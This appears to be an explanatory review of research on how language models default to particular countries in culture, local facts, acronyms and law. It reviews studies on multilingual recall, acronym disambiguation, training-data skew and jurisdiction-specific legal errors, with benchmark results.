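Across 24 open-ended writing tasks, texts resembled each other more when the prompt named the country. GPT-4o, which judged pairs of texts, also rated those texts as more stereotyped. Gemma 2 9B's score rose from about 0.01 to between 0.13 and 0.40, depending on the culture. When asked in English for a recipe for a local dish, for example, Gemma offered ribollita, a Tuscan soup. When the prompt also named the United States, it offered shrimp and grits and described the dish as "distinctly American".

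The same judge rated these texts as more faithful to the culture, so it may have counted some ordinary local detail as stereotype. Stereotypes are a problem in stories and recipes, but they are unlikely to affect an answer about a filing deadline.

Naming a country does not remove the influence of the question's language. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models answered survey questions on topics other than law for 14 Arabic-speaking countries. They gave the same answer for all 14 countries 66.5% of the time when asked in Arabic and 46.5% when asked in English, although people's actual survey responses differ between these countries.

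### Skill in a language and access to local facts

Language can also affect whether a model recalls the facts once the country is clear. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Masked Advantage* with 79 models and 13 languages, each paired with a locale. Their local questions all began with the country's name, as in "In Greece", so the models did not have to choose a country.

Models usually do better in English. A lower score in Greek could mean that a model reads Greek less well or that it has trouble recalling facts about Greece when asked in Greek. To separate these explanations, the researchers used local questions, which require knowledge of the country, and general questions, which do not. They asked both kinds in English and in the local language.

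The two sets differ in difficulty, so the researchers did not compare percentages directly. They used a standard model from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages, while each model has a separate ability for each language and kind of question. The researchers then calculated three differences:

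- general gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
- local gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions
- knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

In the study's own terms, a positive "knowledge gap" means that the model did better on local questions in the local language than its general skill in that language would predict.

| Languages | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
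|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model has an even chance of answering a general question correctly in English, the average gap of −1.22 lowers that chance to 23% in Telugu or Nepali. For a local question with the same even chance in English, the gap of −0.27 lowers it only to 43%. Raw scores are higher in English for both kinds of question, but they don't show that the loss is much smaller on local questions. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

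The strongest models showed the advantage even without the correction. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered local questions better in the local language than in English for most of the languages. These models lose less by working outside English, so that loss no longer cancels out the advantage. Models also tended to do better in the language of the region where they were developed. On local questions in Chinese, the average local gap was +1.07 for Chinese models and +0.28 for the others.

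The calculation is weakened by the fact that the two sets of questions began in different languages. The general questions came from an English test that others had translated, while Zhang and colleagues translated the local questions into English. Translation can make a question harder, and the original versions may have been in the models' training data. Both effects would favour English on general questions and the local language on local ones, the same pattern the study attributes to better access to knowledge. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, and the researchers discarded the poor ones. This reduces the first problem but not the second, so the true advantage may be smaller than the one in the table.

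### Recall or a lucky guess

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler test in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They asked 14 downloadable models which country a person, city, landmark or festival belonged to. They used about 800 questions in each of 13 languages and paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya.

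Several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when the question was in Arabic, but not when it was in English, Hindi or Swahili. The averages show the same pattern.

| Amount of training text in the language | Errors about the language's own country | Errors about other countries |
|---|---|---|
| High (such as English and French) | 3.8% | 29.8% |
| Medium (such as Arabic and Hindi) | 26.7% | 50.5% |
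| Low (such as Nepali and Swahili) | 29.5% | 53.9% |

The best model, Llama 3 70B, made errors on 2.4% of questions about the language's own country and 9.9% of the rest. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 10.0% and 45.8%.

These differences probably overstate how much recall depends on language, because a model can guess the answer from the language of the question. A model that replied "Saudi Arabia" to every question in Arabic would get all the Saudi questions right and all the others wrong. Wang and Suresh found that models associate a language with a country, so this kind of guess is plausible. A fairer comparison would subtract the cases where a model wrongly answers with the language's own country.

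Guessing the country from the language can't explain every failure. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B in English where Dijon is, it answered France. When they asked in Hindi, it confused Dijon with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil, whereas a guess based on the language would have been India.

Recall also varies with language in tests whose answers are not countries. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same trivia questions to models in several languages and found uneven results across languages, even in some models with more than 20 billion parameters. *SWORD* (2026), which tested whether models reject false statements, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash performed consistently across languages, while Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo did not.

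A wrong answer in one language doesn't always mean that a model lacks the fact. A model might give the wrong German benefit rule in Chinese, even after the user has named Germany, yet give the right one in German. *PolyFact* (2026) points to studies of models' internal workings that suggest two possible causes. The model may fail to connect the question to what it learned in another language, or it may find the right concept but fail to express it in the language of the reply.

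## How does a model choose among the meanings of one acronym or institution name?

A model that reads "CPS" in a question has to choose between the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, and child protective services, the American agencies that investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. The choice depends on how common each meaning was in the model's training text and on the other words in the question.

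### Weighing the common meaning against a clue

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence, combines a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the probability of each meaning before considering the rest of the question. The likelihood is the probability that a clue, such as a particular word, would appear if that meaning were correct. Multiplying the two for each meaning, then dividing by the sum of the products for all meanings, gives the updated probability.

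Suppose 80% of the uses of "CPS" in a model's training text are American and 20% are British. (These numbers are invented and ignore other meanings, such as the Current Population Survey.) A user writes, "My solicitor has had a letter from the CPS. What happens next?" Suppose also that "solicitor", a British word for a kind of lawyer, appears in 1% of the American passages about CPS and 20% of the British ones.

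| Meaning | Prior | Likelihood of "solicitor" | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protective services | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| Crown Prosecution Service | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.83 |

The American meaning of "CPS" starts out four times as likely as the British one, so a clue has to be more than four times as common in British passages as in American ones to make the British meaning more likely. "Solicitor" is twenty times as common in British passages, so it makes the British meaning five times as likely as the American one. "Court" would help much less, because both kinds of CPS go to court.

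The same clue can fail for a country with less text. If the local meaning accounted for only 2% of uses, a word twenty times as common in local passages would raise that meaning's probability to 29%, and the foreign meaning would still be more likely.

If the user asks only "What does the CPS do?", the question gives no clue about which CPS is meant. A model that always gives the most likely meaning will describe child protective services every time, so an 80% share of the text becomes 100% of the answers. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) predicts a broader exaggeration of this kind, in which cultural knowledge from English texts makes up a larger share of models' output than of their training data, but it does not measure the effect.

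Chatbots usually add some randomness when they pick words, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 1, a model would choose the American meaning 80% of the time. At 0.5, the calculation squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which raises the American share to 94%. A British user would therefore get the right meaning one time in five at best, whereas an answer that gave both meanings would serve everyone who asks.

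A language model learns to predict the next word rather than carrying out this calculation as a separate step, though a perfect predictor's answers would match the rule. Real models do respond to clues. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word sharply reduced how much difference it made to name the country. Spelling and vocabulary follow a similar pattern. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found that models write mostly American English when a prompt just asks for English. Asking for British English shifts them towards British forms, but not always enough to override the American default.

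Models can also give a clue too little weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements that came in two groups. The groups shared most of their words, but each had its own distinguishing words and its own answer. One group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers then gave the models prompts with the rarer group's distinguishing words and counted how often the models gave the commoner group's answer. They divided this error rate by the rate at which the models recalled the commoner answer correctly, and the result fitted

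R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio between the groups and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds about the same amount to the relative error rate.

Bayes' rule would not produce these errors, because the distinguishing words appeared only with the rarer answer and so were enough to identify it, whatever the ratio. The errors also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and when the model was larger. A long question about the CPS with a single British word might therefore still get an American answer. The data were artificial and unrelated to countries, so the size of this effect for real acronyms is unknown.

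### Research on acronyms

Software for expanding acronyms is older than chatbots, and much of it combines a dictionary of possible expansions with a model that picks the most likely one from the surrounding text, as *MadDog* (2021) does. *Structured abbreviation expansion in context* (2021) uses a noisy-channel model, which multiplies the probability of a full phrase by the probability that someone would shorten it that way. The model expanded improvised abbreviations about as accurately as people did.

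A competition at the 2022 AAAI conference tested how well systems use context to expand acronyms in English, French and Spanish. *ADBCMM* (Weng, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes its 30,237 items: 3,717 from English legal text, 9,000 from English scientific text, 9,573 in French and 7,947 in Spanish. Each item consists of a sentence containing an acronym and a dictionary of possible expansions. In a sentence about converting traditional Chinese text into "SC", for example, the right expansion is "simplified Chinese", not "system combination". The acronyms in the test sets did not appear in the training sets, so a system could not just memorise the most common expansion of each one.

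Weng and colleagues won the French and Spanish parts with macro F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.88, against 0.78 and 0.83 for the runners-up. Macro F1 counts rare expansions as heavily as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. The team trained a model on all the languages together and then on one language alone, which raised its score on practice data from 0.66 to 0.76 in French and from 0.68 to 0.84 in Spanish.

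Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022) more than doubled a language model's accuracy at expanding abbreviations by giving it one earlier turn of the conversation. Their system, described in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, lets people with severe motor impairments type little more than the first letter of each word.

A model can't use context to pick the right expansion of an acronym if it never learned that expansion. In *ACE-ICD* (2025), a study of medical records, 93.7% of the terms that a model with 1 billion parameters marked as acronyms were real acronyms, but it expanded only 18.8% correctly. A model with 70 billion parameters expanded 60.8% correctly. In some cases the small model probably hadn't learned the right meaning, and in others it probably chose wrongly between meanings it had learned, but the overall accuracy doesn't separate these errors.

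None of these studies tested whether a model's choice follows the user's country. The competition would score a French item the same way whether it came from Paris or Montreal. The annotators for *Structured abbreviation expansion in context* all worked in the United States, and the paper warns that using their labels for other English-speaking communities would probably introduce bias. No published test appears to ask about the same acronym for users in two countries and check both answers, so there is no measure of how often a chatbot answers a British user's question about the CPS by describing child protective services.

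### Switching between countries

The closest benchmark to such a test is LocalNewsQA, by Mukherjee and colleagues, but its questions go in the other direction, from a public role to the institution that fills it. For example, a question might be which department publishes the census, and in Sri Lanka the answer is the Department of Census and Statistics.

The benchmark has 18,700 English questions, each with four options, and all but 1,700 name the country. The questions cover 17 places: the United States, Canada, Jamaica, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Malaysia, the Philippines and Hong Kong. All have English-language news, so the results provide little evidence about countries without it.

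GPT-5.4 wrote 41,002 candidate questions. Automatic checks then searched for web sources that supported the answers. Questions that didn't name a country needed support for different answers in two countries. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 questions from the final set. They accepted all 50 that named a country and 46 of the 50 that did not. Most of the four rejected questions had answers that didn't clearly differ between the two countries.

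Some questions still reveal the country through their wording. One asks what the two kindergarten years are called when "a province" expands its programme. The answer is JK and SK in Canada and pre-K and K in the United States, but the word "province" suggests Canada because the United States has states instead.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained models called MAPLE on news articles from around the world to test whether models can learn to connect facts with countries. Each model was trained on 41.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one version, every article began with its web address, country and continent. The other version used the same articles, model design and amount of training, but without these labels.

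At test time, both versions received the labels and a sentence naming the country. A model passed a pair if it rated the Canadian answer above the American one when the prompt named Canada, and the American answer above the Canadian one when the prompt named the United States. This is the paired-switching rate:

| Model size | Labels at test time only | Labels in training and at test time | Difference |
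|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Without labels at test time, the rate is zero by design, because the two prompts in a pair are identical.

These results support the idea that many wrong-country answers are selection errors. Both versions were trained on the same articles, so they had the same facts available. The labels could help a model connect those facts with the right country, but they didn't supply facts such as who runs the census in Sri Lanka. The gap between the versions was also larger on questions that didn't name a country. The 3-billion-parameter model that had labels in training and at test time was 9.2 points more accurate on those questions than a model that never received labels, and 2.1 points more accurate on questions that named a country.

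Most of the switching did not depend on labels in training. The 3-billion-parameter model trained without them switched on 21.36% of pairs when the prompt gave the country. Some ordinary small models responded as strongly to labels added at test time, but the response varied widely. Switching rose by 25.3 points for the base version of Qwen2.5 3B and by only 3.6 points for the newer Qwen3.5 4B.

Labels help a model organise the text it was trained on, but they don't make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's articles out of training, the model became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.

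The low switching rates limit what the experiment can show. A model that ranked the two answers at random would pass 25% of pairs, so 24.13% is no better than chance, and the gain in accuracy is better evidence that the model was using the country sensibly. The smaller model's rates are far below 25%, which suggests that it usually ranked the answers the same way whichever country the prompt named. A stricter measure requires the model to choose the right one of four options for both countries. Random guessing would pass 6.25% of pairs on this measure, while the smaller labelled model passed 1.9% and the larger passed 8.8%.

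The benefit of labels in training is also small. The 2.77-point difference is about 47 of the 1,700 pairs, and it comes from a single training run of each version, so another run could give a somewhat different result. Part of the benefit may come from the format, since the models trained without labels had no training articles that began with a label. Training a third version on shuffled labels would show how much of the benefit depends on the labels being correct.

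It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Labels helped the 3-billion-parameter model more than the 1-billion-parameter model, but only the larger model's prompt told it to answer for the named country and "not a different country". Commercial chatbots are probably far larger than either, and also go through instruction tuning.

The web address label alone gave nearly all the improvement in predicting text, more than the country or continent label alone. About 35% of the addresses had a national ending such as ".uk", and many others contained the name of a local newspaper. Developers who strip addresses from training text therefore remove a clue to which country each fact belongs to.

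### Where the default comes from

Four explanations for why a model defaults to a particular country have some support: the mix of training text, weak learning of rare facts, transfer between languages, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Experiments provide causal evidence for parts of the first three. But none of these experiments varied the amount of text from each country and measured the effect on the model's default, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

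American text dominates the training collections that researchers have been able to inspect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 175,000 pages from C4, a widely used collection of English web text, and found that 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. A server's location is a rough guide to where its text was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that most pages in five collections came from American servers, and most of the rest from servers in other English-speaking countries.

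Nayeem and Rafiei avoided the problem of server location by looking at the language itself. They compared how often the American and British forms in 1,813 pairs appeared in six collections. They also scored longer phrases by how common each was in American and British books. On a test set of news articles, the second method identified the variety of English correctly 93% of the time.

| Collection | American share of spellings | American share of vocabulary | American share by phrases |
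|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| RefinedWeb | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

American forms are also more common than British ones in the data used for later training. In 21 public datasets for instruction tuning and related steps, 76% of the matched forms were American, and in one group of safety data the share was 87%. For all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, American forms were easier to predict than British ones in the same sentence.

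The invented 80% in the CPS example is close to these shares, but the shares measure spelling, not which country an article is about. An article in American spelling may be about Manila. The audit also doesn't show that changing the mixture would change the default country. The best causal evidence on this point is the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, where making one answer more common in training caused models to give it in place of the rarer one.

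A model may also give another country's answer because it never properly learned the local one. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with 10,000.

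People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions from the training data, and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already failed most of them.

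This is strong evidence that scarce text causes knowledge gaps. It doesn't show whether a model with such a gap gives the American answer, another country's answer or an invented one, because the experiment recorded only whether answers were right.

More text from the usual sources may not help much, because a fact that was scarce in one collection was usually scarce in the others. The models in the experiment are old, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later work and concludes that failures on rare and cultural knowledge have persisted even as larger models have improved on average.

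Developers want a model that learns a fact in English to be able to use it in Korean. This transfer is useful for facts that are the same everywhere, such as the share of water in the human body, but harmful for facts that vary by country, such as the emergency number. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four ways of encouraging transfer on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. It measured transfer with general academic questions. To measure local knowledge, it used questions about everyday life and removed phrases such as "in Greece", so that only the language suggested the country.

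All four methods raised the average score on general questions, by between 0.3 and 2.3 points, but lowered the score on local ones. One method trained the model to prefer a reply in the language of the question over the same reply in another language. It raised the general score by 1.9 points and lowered the local score by 3.4, the largest loss of the four. The method with the smallest general gain involved no training and instead pushed the model's internal state towards the state it has when reading English, but it still made local answers less accurate.

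This is causal evidence, because the researchers started from one model and changed it. The losses can't have come from general damage to the model, since its general scores went up. But the losses were a few points on one model, and the wrong answers to local questions were not necessarily American ones.

Zhang and colleagues studied 13 locales and found that models often have better access to local facts in the local language. They propose improving models' general skill in local languages to bring out that knowledge, but the experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that some ways of doing so would make local answers worse.

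**Instruction tuning and preference training.** The evidence for this explanation is the weakest. In instruction tuning, developers train a base model on example conversations. In preference training, which usually follows, they adjust the model towards replies that people or another model rated highly. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared 7-billion-parameter models, now several generations old, before and after these steps.

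On 245 survey questions, the base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The models also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil. The survey covered opinions, and a model that shares American views on religion can still give the right tax deadline for Lagos.

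Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows that the tuning as a whole made a difference, but not which part of it was responsible. This limitation also applies to Mor-Lan and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning raised global bias. Ryan and colleagues studied models that others had trained, so they could not change one part of the training at a time, and they left causal tests to later work.

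Their other results suggest that the example conversations matter more than the ratings. In a word-guessing game, before tuning, models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Training one model on example conversations raised its accuracy by 36 points for American speakers and 20 for Indian speakers, and preference training then changed little.

Ryan and colleagues also examined a reward model, which scores replies during preference training. They had it rank countries on questions such as which has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched the one Americans gave in a 2017 opinion poll (correlation 0.93). But the chatbot trained with those scores did not reproduce the ranking, and its answers about countries stayed close to those of the base model it came from.

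## How do models handle legal terms and the law of different places?

People in Texas and England both use the term "common-law marriage" for a couple who live together as husband and wife without a wedding. Living this way can make the couple legally married in Texas, but not in England, however long they live together. A model can explain the term correctly only for a particular place, and tests show that models know the law of some places much better than others.

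### One term in three legal systems

According to the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs*, a couple in Texas has a common-law marriage if they agree to be married, then live together in the state as a married couple and present themselves to others as married. Both must be at least 18, unrelated and not married to anyone else. The marriage has the same legal standing as any other, so ending it requires a divorce. But if neither of them files anything to prove the marriage within two years of separating, the state presumes that it never existed.

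England and Wales have no such status, however long a couple has lived together and whether or not they have children. The UK government's *A fairer end to relationships* (2026), a consultation on changing the law, reports that 47% of people there believe it exists. When an unmarried couple separates, a court can decide who owns their home and order support for their children, but it cannot divide a pension or make one partner support the other. If one partner dies without a will, the other inherits nothing automatically and has to ask a court for a share.

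Scotland has no common-law marriage either, according to the Scottish Government's *Marriage and civil partnership guide*. The *Family Law (Scotland) Act 2006* ended something similar, called "marriage by cohabitation with habit and repute". A court can still recognise such a marriage if the couple met the conditions before the change, but this is very rare. Unlike in England, a partner in Scotland can ask a court for money within one year of the couple ceasing to live together. If one partner dies without a will, the limit is six months.

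An answer about this term that uses the wrong country's law could harm the person asking. Someone in Leeds who gets the Texan answer may think they and their partner are already married and don't need wills. Someone in Houston who gets the English answer may marry again without divorcing. Someone in Glasgow who gets the Texan answer may think they have two years to act, when the Scottish deadline is one year.

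The English answer would mislead the person in Glasgow less obviously. "There is no such thing as common-law marriage" is correct in both England and Scotland, but someone who stops reading there may never learn about the Scottish claim. A test that checked only whether that sentence was correct would not detect the problem.

Naming a country doesn't always settle which law applies, as Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*. In a dispute between a Finnish buyer and a Spanish seller, one EU regulation determines which country's courts can hear the case, and another determines which country's law those courts apply. Most tests of legal knowledge avoid this problem by naming a place whose law is assumed to apply.

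### The same problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

It is hard to compare how well a model knows the law of two places. A test of every Californian statute and a test of every statute in New South Wales would differ in length, subject and difficulty, so comparing the scores would tell us little. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. For example, if a tenant moved out 45 days ago and the landlord still has the deposit, how long can the landlord keep it? Tenants in all three cities in the study can have this problem, even though the rules are in different kinds of law.

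The researchers took 100 problems from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, with 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. They shortened each problem to one or two sentences and a question, and removed words that revealed the place, such as "DMV", the American name for a vehicle licensing office. They then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and gave each version to three models from late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

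Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported the answer and summarise that provision. Two qualified lawyers looked up the citations in the 900 replies and compared the summaries with the law. Where both labelled the same replies, they agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66.

| Share of replies with an error | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
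| Major errors, all models | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Any error, all models | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Any error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 57% | 65% |
| Any error, GPT-4o | 43% | 58% | 55% |
| Any error, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 49% | 63% |

Every model had its lowest error rate in Los Angeles, and the differences between the cities are too large to attribute to chance when the models' results are combined. London and Sydney are harder to rank against each other, because GPT-4o did slightly worse in London.

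These rates don't show how often the models gave bad advice. One reply about the deposit correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days, but it cited the wrong subsection, so the lawyers recorded a minor error. The rate of major errors is a better guide, though it also depends on the citation. When asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before the final court date, a model replied that the court could continue without the defendant and issue an arrest warrant, but the section it cited was about parole and similar orders. The lawyers recorded a major error because the model's summary had nothing to do with that section. They did not judge whether the advice was right.

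The totals also make Gemini look more accurate, because a quarter of its replies cited no law, and the study counted these in the total but not as errors. Among replies that cited a law, Gemini's error rate was 71%, compared with 56% for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o. Leaving out replies that cited no law raises the rates for the three cities to 50%, 61% and 68%, in the same order.

Curran and colleagues named the city in every prompt, so their study mainly measures knowledge gaps, whereas *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* left the place out to find the models' defaults. Curran and colleagues' labels don't record whether a wrong summary described another place's rule, so a few of the errors could still be confusion between places. Only 0.5% of replies cited a law that didn't exist. When the models made mistakes, they usually named a real law but got the section or its contents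 wrong.

Part of Los Angeles's advantage may come from how California organises its law. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. For family law questions, they usually cited the California Family Code in Los Angeles, but could cite any of several acts in London. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models cited more laws for London than for Sydney but made fewer errors. The problems may also suit American law better if many of the original posts were American, as the need to remove "DMV" suggests.

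### Federal and state law in Australia

The gap between the cities depends heavily on the subject.

| Share of replies with any error | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

The models answered employment questions about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles, but their error rate on housing questions was 24 percentage points higher for Sydney. In Australia, employment law is mostly federal, while each state has its own tenancy law.

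The two laws the models cited most often for Sydney show the same contrast. The models cited the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, 33 times, and 39% of those replies contained errors. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and all of those replies contained errors.

Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn a law better when more people write about it online. The Fair Work Act applies across Australia, while the tenancy act covers only New South Wales, which has 8 million people compared with California's 39 million. The researchers had no access to the training data, so this remains a hypothesis. It fits the earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models answer more accurately when more training documents mention a fact. Housing was also the hardest subject in Los Angeles and London, so part of the contrast within Australia comes from the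 subject. But the subject can't explain why answers for Sydney fell so far behind those for Los Angeles on housing and not at all on employment.

A model's score on "Australian law" could mislead someone renting in Sydney, because a good result on federal law could hide a very poor one on the state law that governs the tenancy.

### Asking the same question ten times

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and evaluated only the most common reply. They set the temperature to zero, which should remove randomness, but the replies still varied. The variation let them check whether more frequent replies were more likely to be right.

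The error rate tended to fall as the most common reply appeared more often. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major errors, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell at every step from one identical reply to ten. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned a rule gives the same answer repeatedly, while a model that is guessing has several possible answers of similar probability.

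The correlation makes agreement between replies look like a better sign of accuracy than it is. It appears to compare average error rates at each level of agreement, so it doesn't show how well agreement predicts whether a particular reply is right. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was −0.60, which is weak enough to be due to chance. The researchers also treated two replies as the same only if they matched word for word, so harmless changes in phrasing counted as disagreement.

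Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also unlikely to reveal that it has chosen the wrong country, because it may make the same mistake every time. For example, it could give a user in Spain the American emergency number ten times out of ten.

### Results on newer models

The error rates in *Place Matters* come from models that their makers have since replaced several times, but newer models don't necessarily cite the law more accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of false citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

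In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models, without web access, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions that the models had to answer in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. This score measures how closely a reply's content matches an expert's answer, not the share of answers that were right. Only about half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist.

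Ranking the models by their multiple-choice scores gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their written answers (rank correlation 0.94). The multiple-choice scores are therefore useful for choosing between models, but they are little help in judging how far to trust one. The study has no equivalent questions about another country's law, so it can't show whether the same models would do better on American law.

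Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared two legal systems by testing three free models on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on the Saudi data protection law. One set of questions asked which article deals with a given matter, such as sending personal data abroad.

| Correct article cited | EU law | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |
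| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% |

Models often recall local facts better in the local language, as Zhang, Fei and colleagues found, but here asking in Arabic rather than English made no consistent difference. The models probably hadn't learned the Saudi article numbers well in either language. The law they knew almost perfectly was European, so a simple bias towards the United States doesn't explain this gap.

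Alrajeh also looked for signs that models fill gaps in their knowledge of Saudi law with the better-known GDPR. Some questions were about which Saudi article grants a right that exists in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move one's data to another service. A model that fills gaps this way might cite Article 20, which grants that right in the GDPR.

In 15 such replies, no model used the GDPR's number. When the models invented citations, they chose other articles of the Saudi law, which are harder for a layperson to recognise as wrong. But a model that cites any Saudi article for this right still treats a European right as part of Saudi law. The question encouraged that mistake by implying that the right existed, although the models could always reply that there was no such article. Across all unanswerable questions about Saudi law, the models invented a citation 48%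 of the time.

Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned replies because of limits on free use, and only 55 of those came from Gemini. The difference between the two laws is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but 15 replies are too few to rule out borrowing.

### Matching rules to the right legal system

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists "cross-jurisdiction transfer", where a model applies a rule from one legal system in another, as a failure to test for. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CROSSLEX*, built a benchmark for this failure with 6,149 questions on the law of China, California and Germany.

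Every question starts with facts that don't indicate the country. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, given before or after the purchase.

The researchers designed the wrong options to catch particular mistakes. They wrote at least three templates for wrong answers for each of 55 legal issues. Some options apply one place's rule to another, such as California's rule to a German contract. A model that has learned a rule but not where it applies should be likely to choose these. Other options reverse the correct conclusion, apply a rule too broadly or rely on the wrong legal source.

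The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a question names one place and the model chooses the right conclusion for it. In the second, each option gives a conclusion for each of the three places, and the model has to choose the option in which all three are correct. In the third, the model has to match each place to a conclusion from a pool.

| Share answered correctly | One place | One option covering all three | Matching each place |
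|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right conclusions but often can't match them to the right legal systems. The second task hides this weakness because a model can rule out an option by spotting a single mistake. For example, a model that reliably identifies the Californian rule can reject every option that misstates it, even if it has learned little about German law.

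Scores on the first two tasks are high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on its answer and cited suitable sources, after which legal reviewers checked it. This removed many questions that are difficult for current models, so a score near 100% doesn't mean a model has mastered German contract law.

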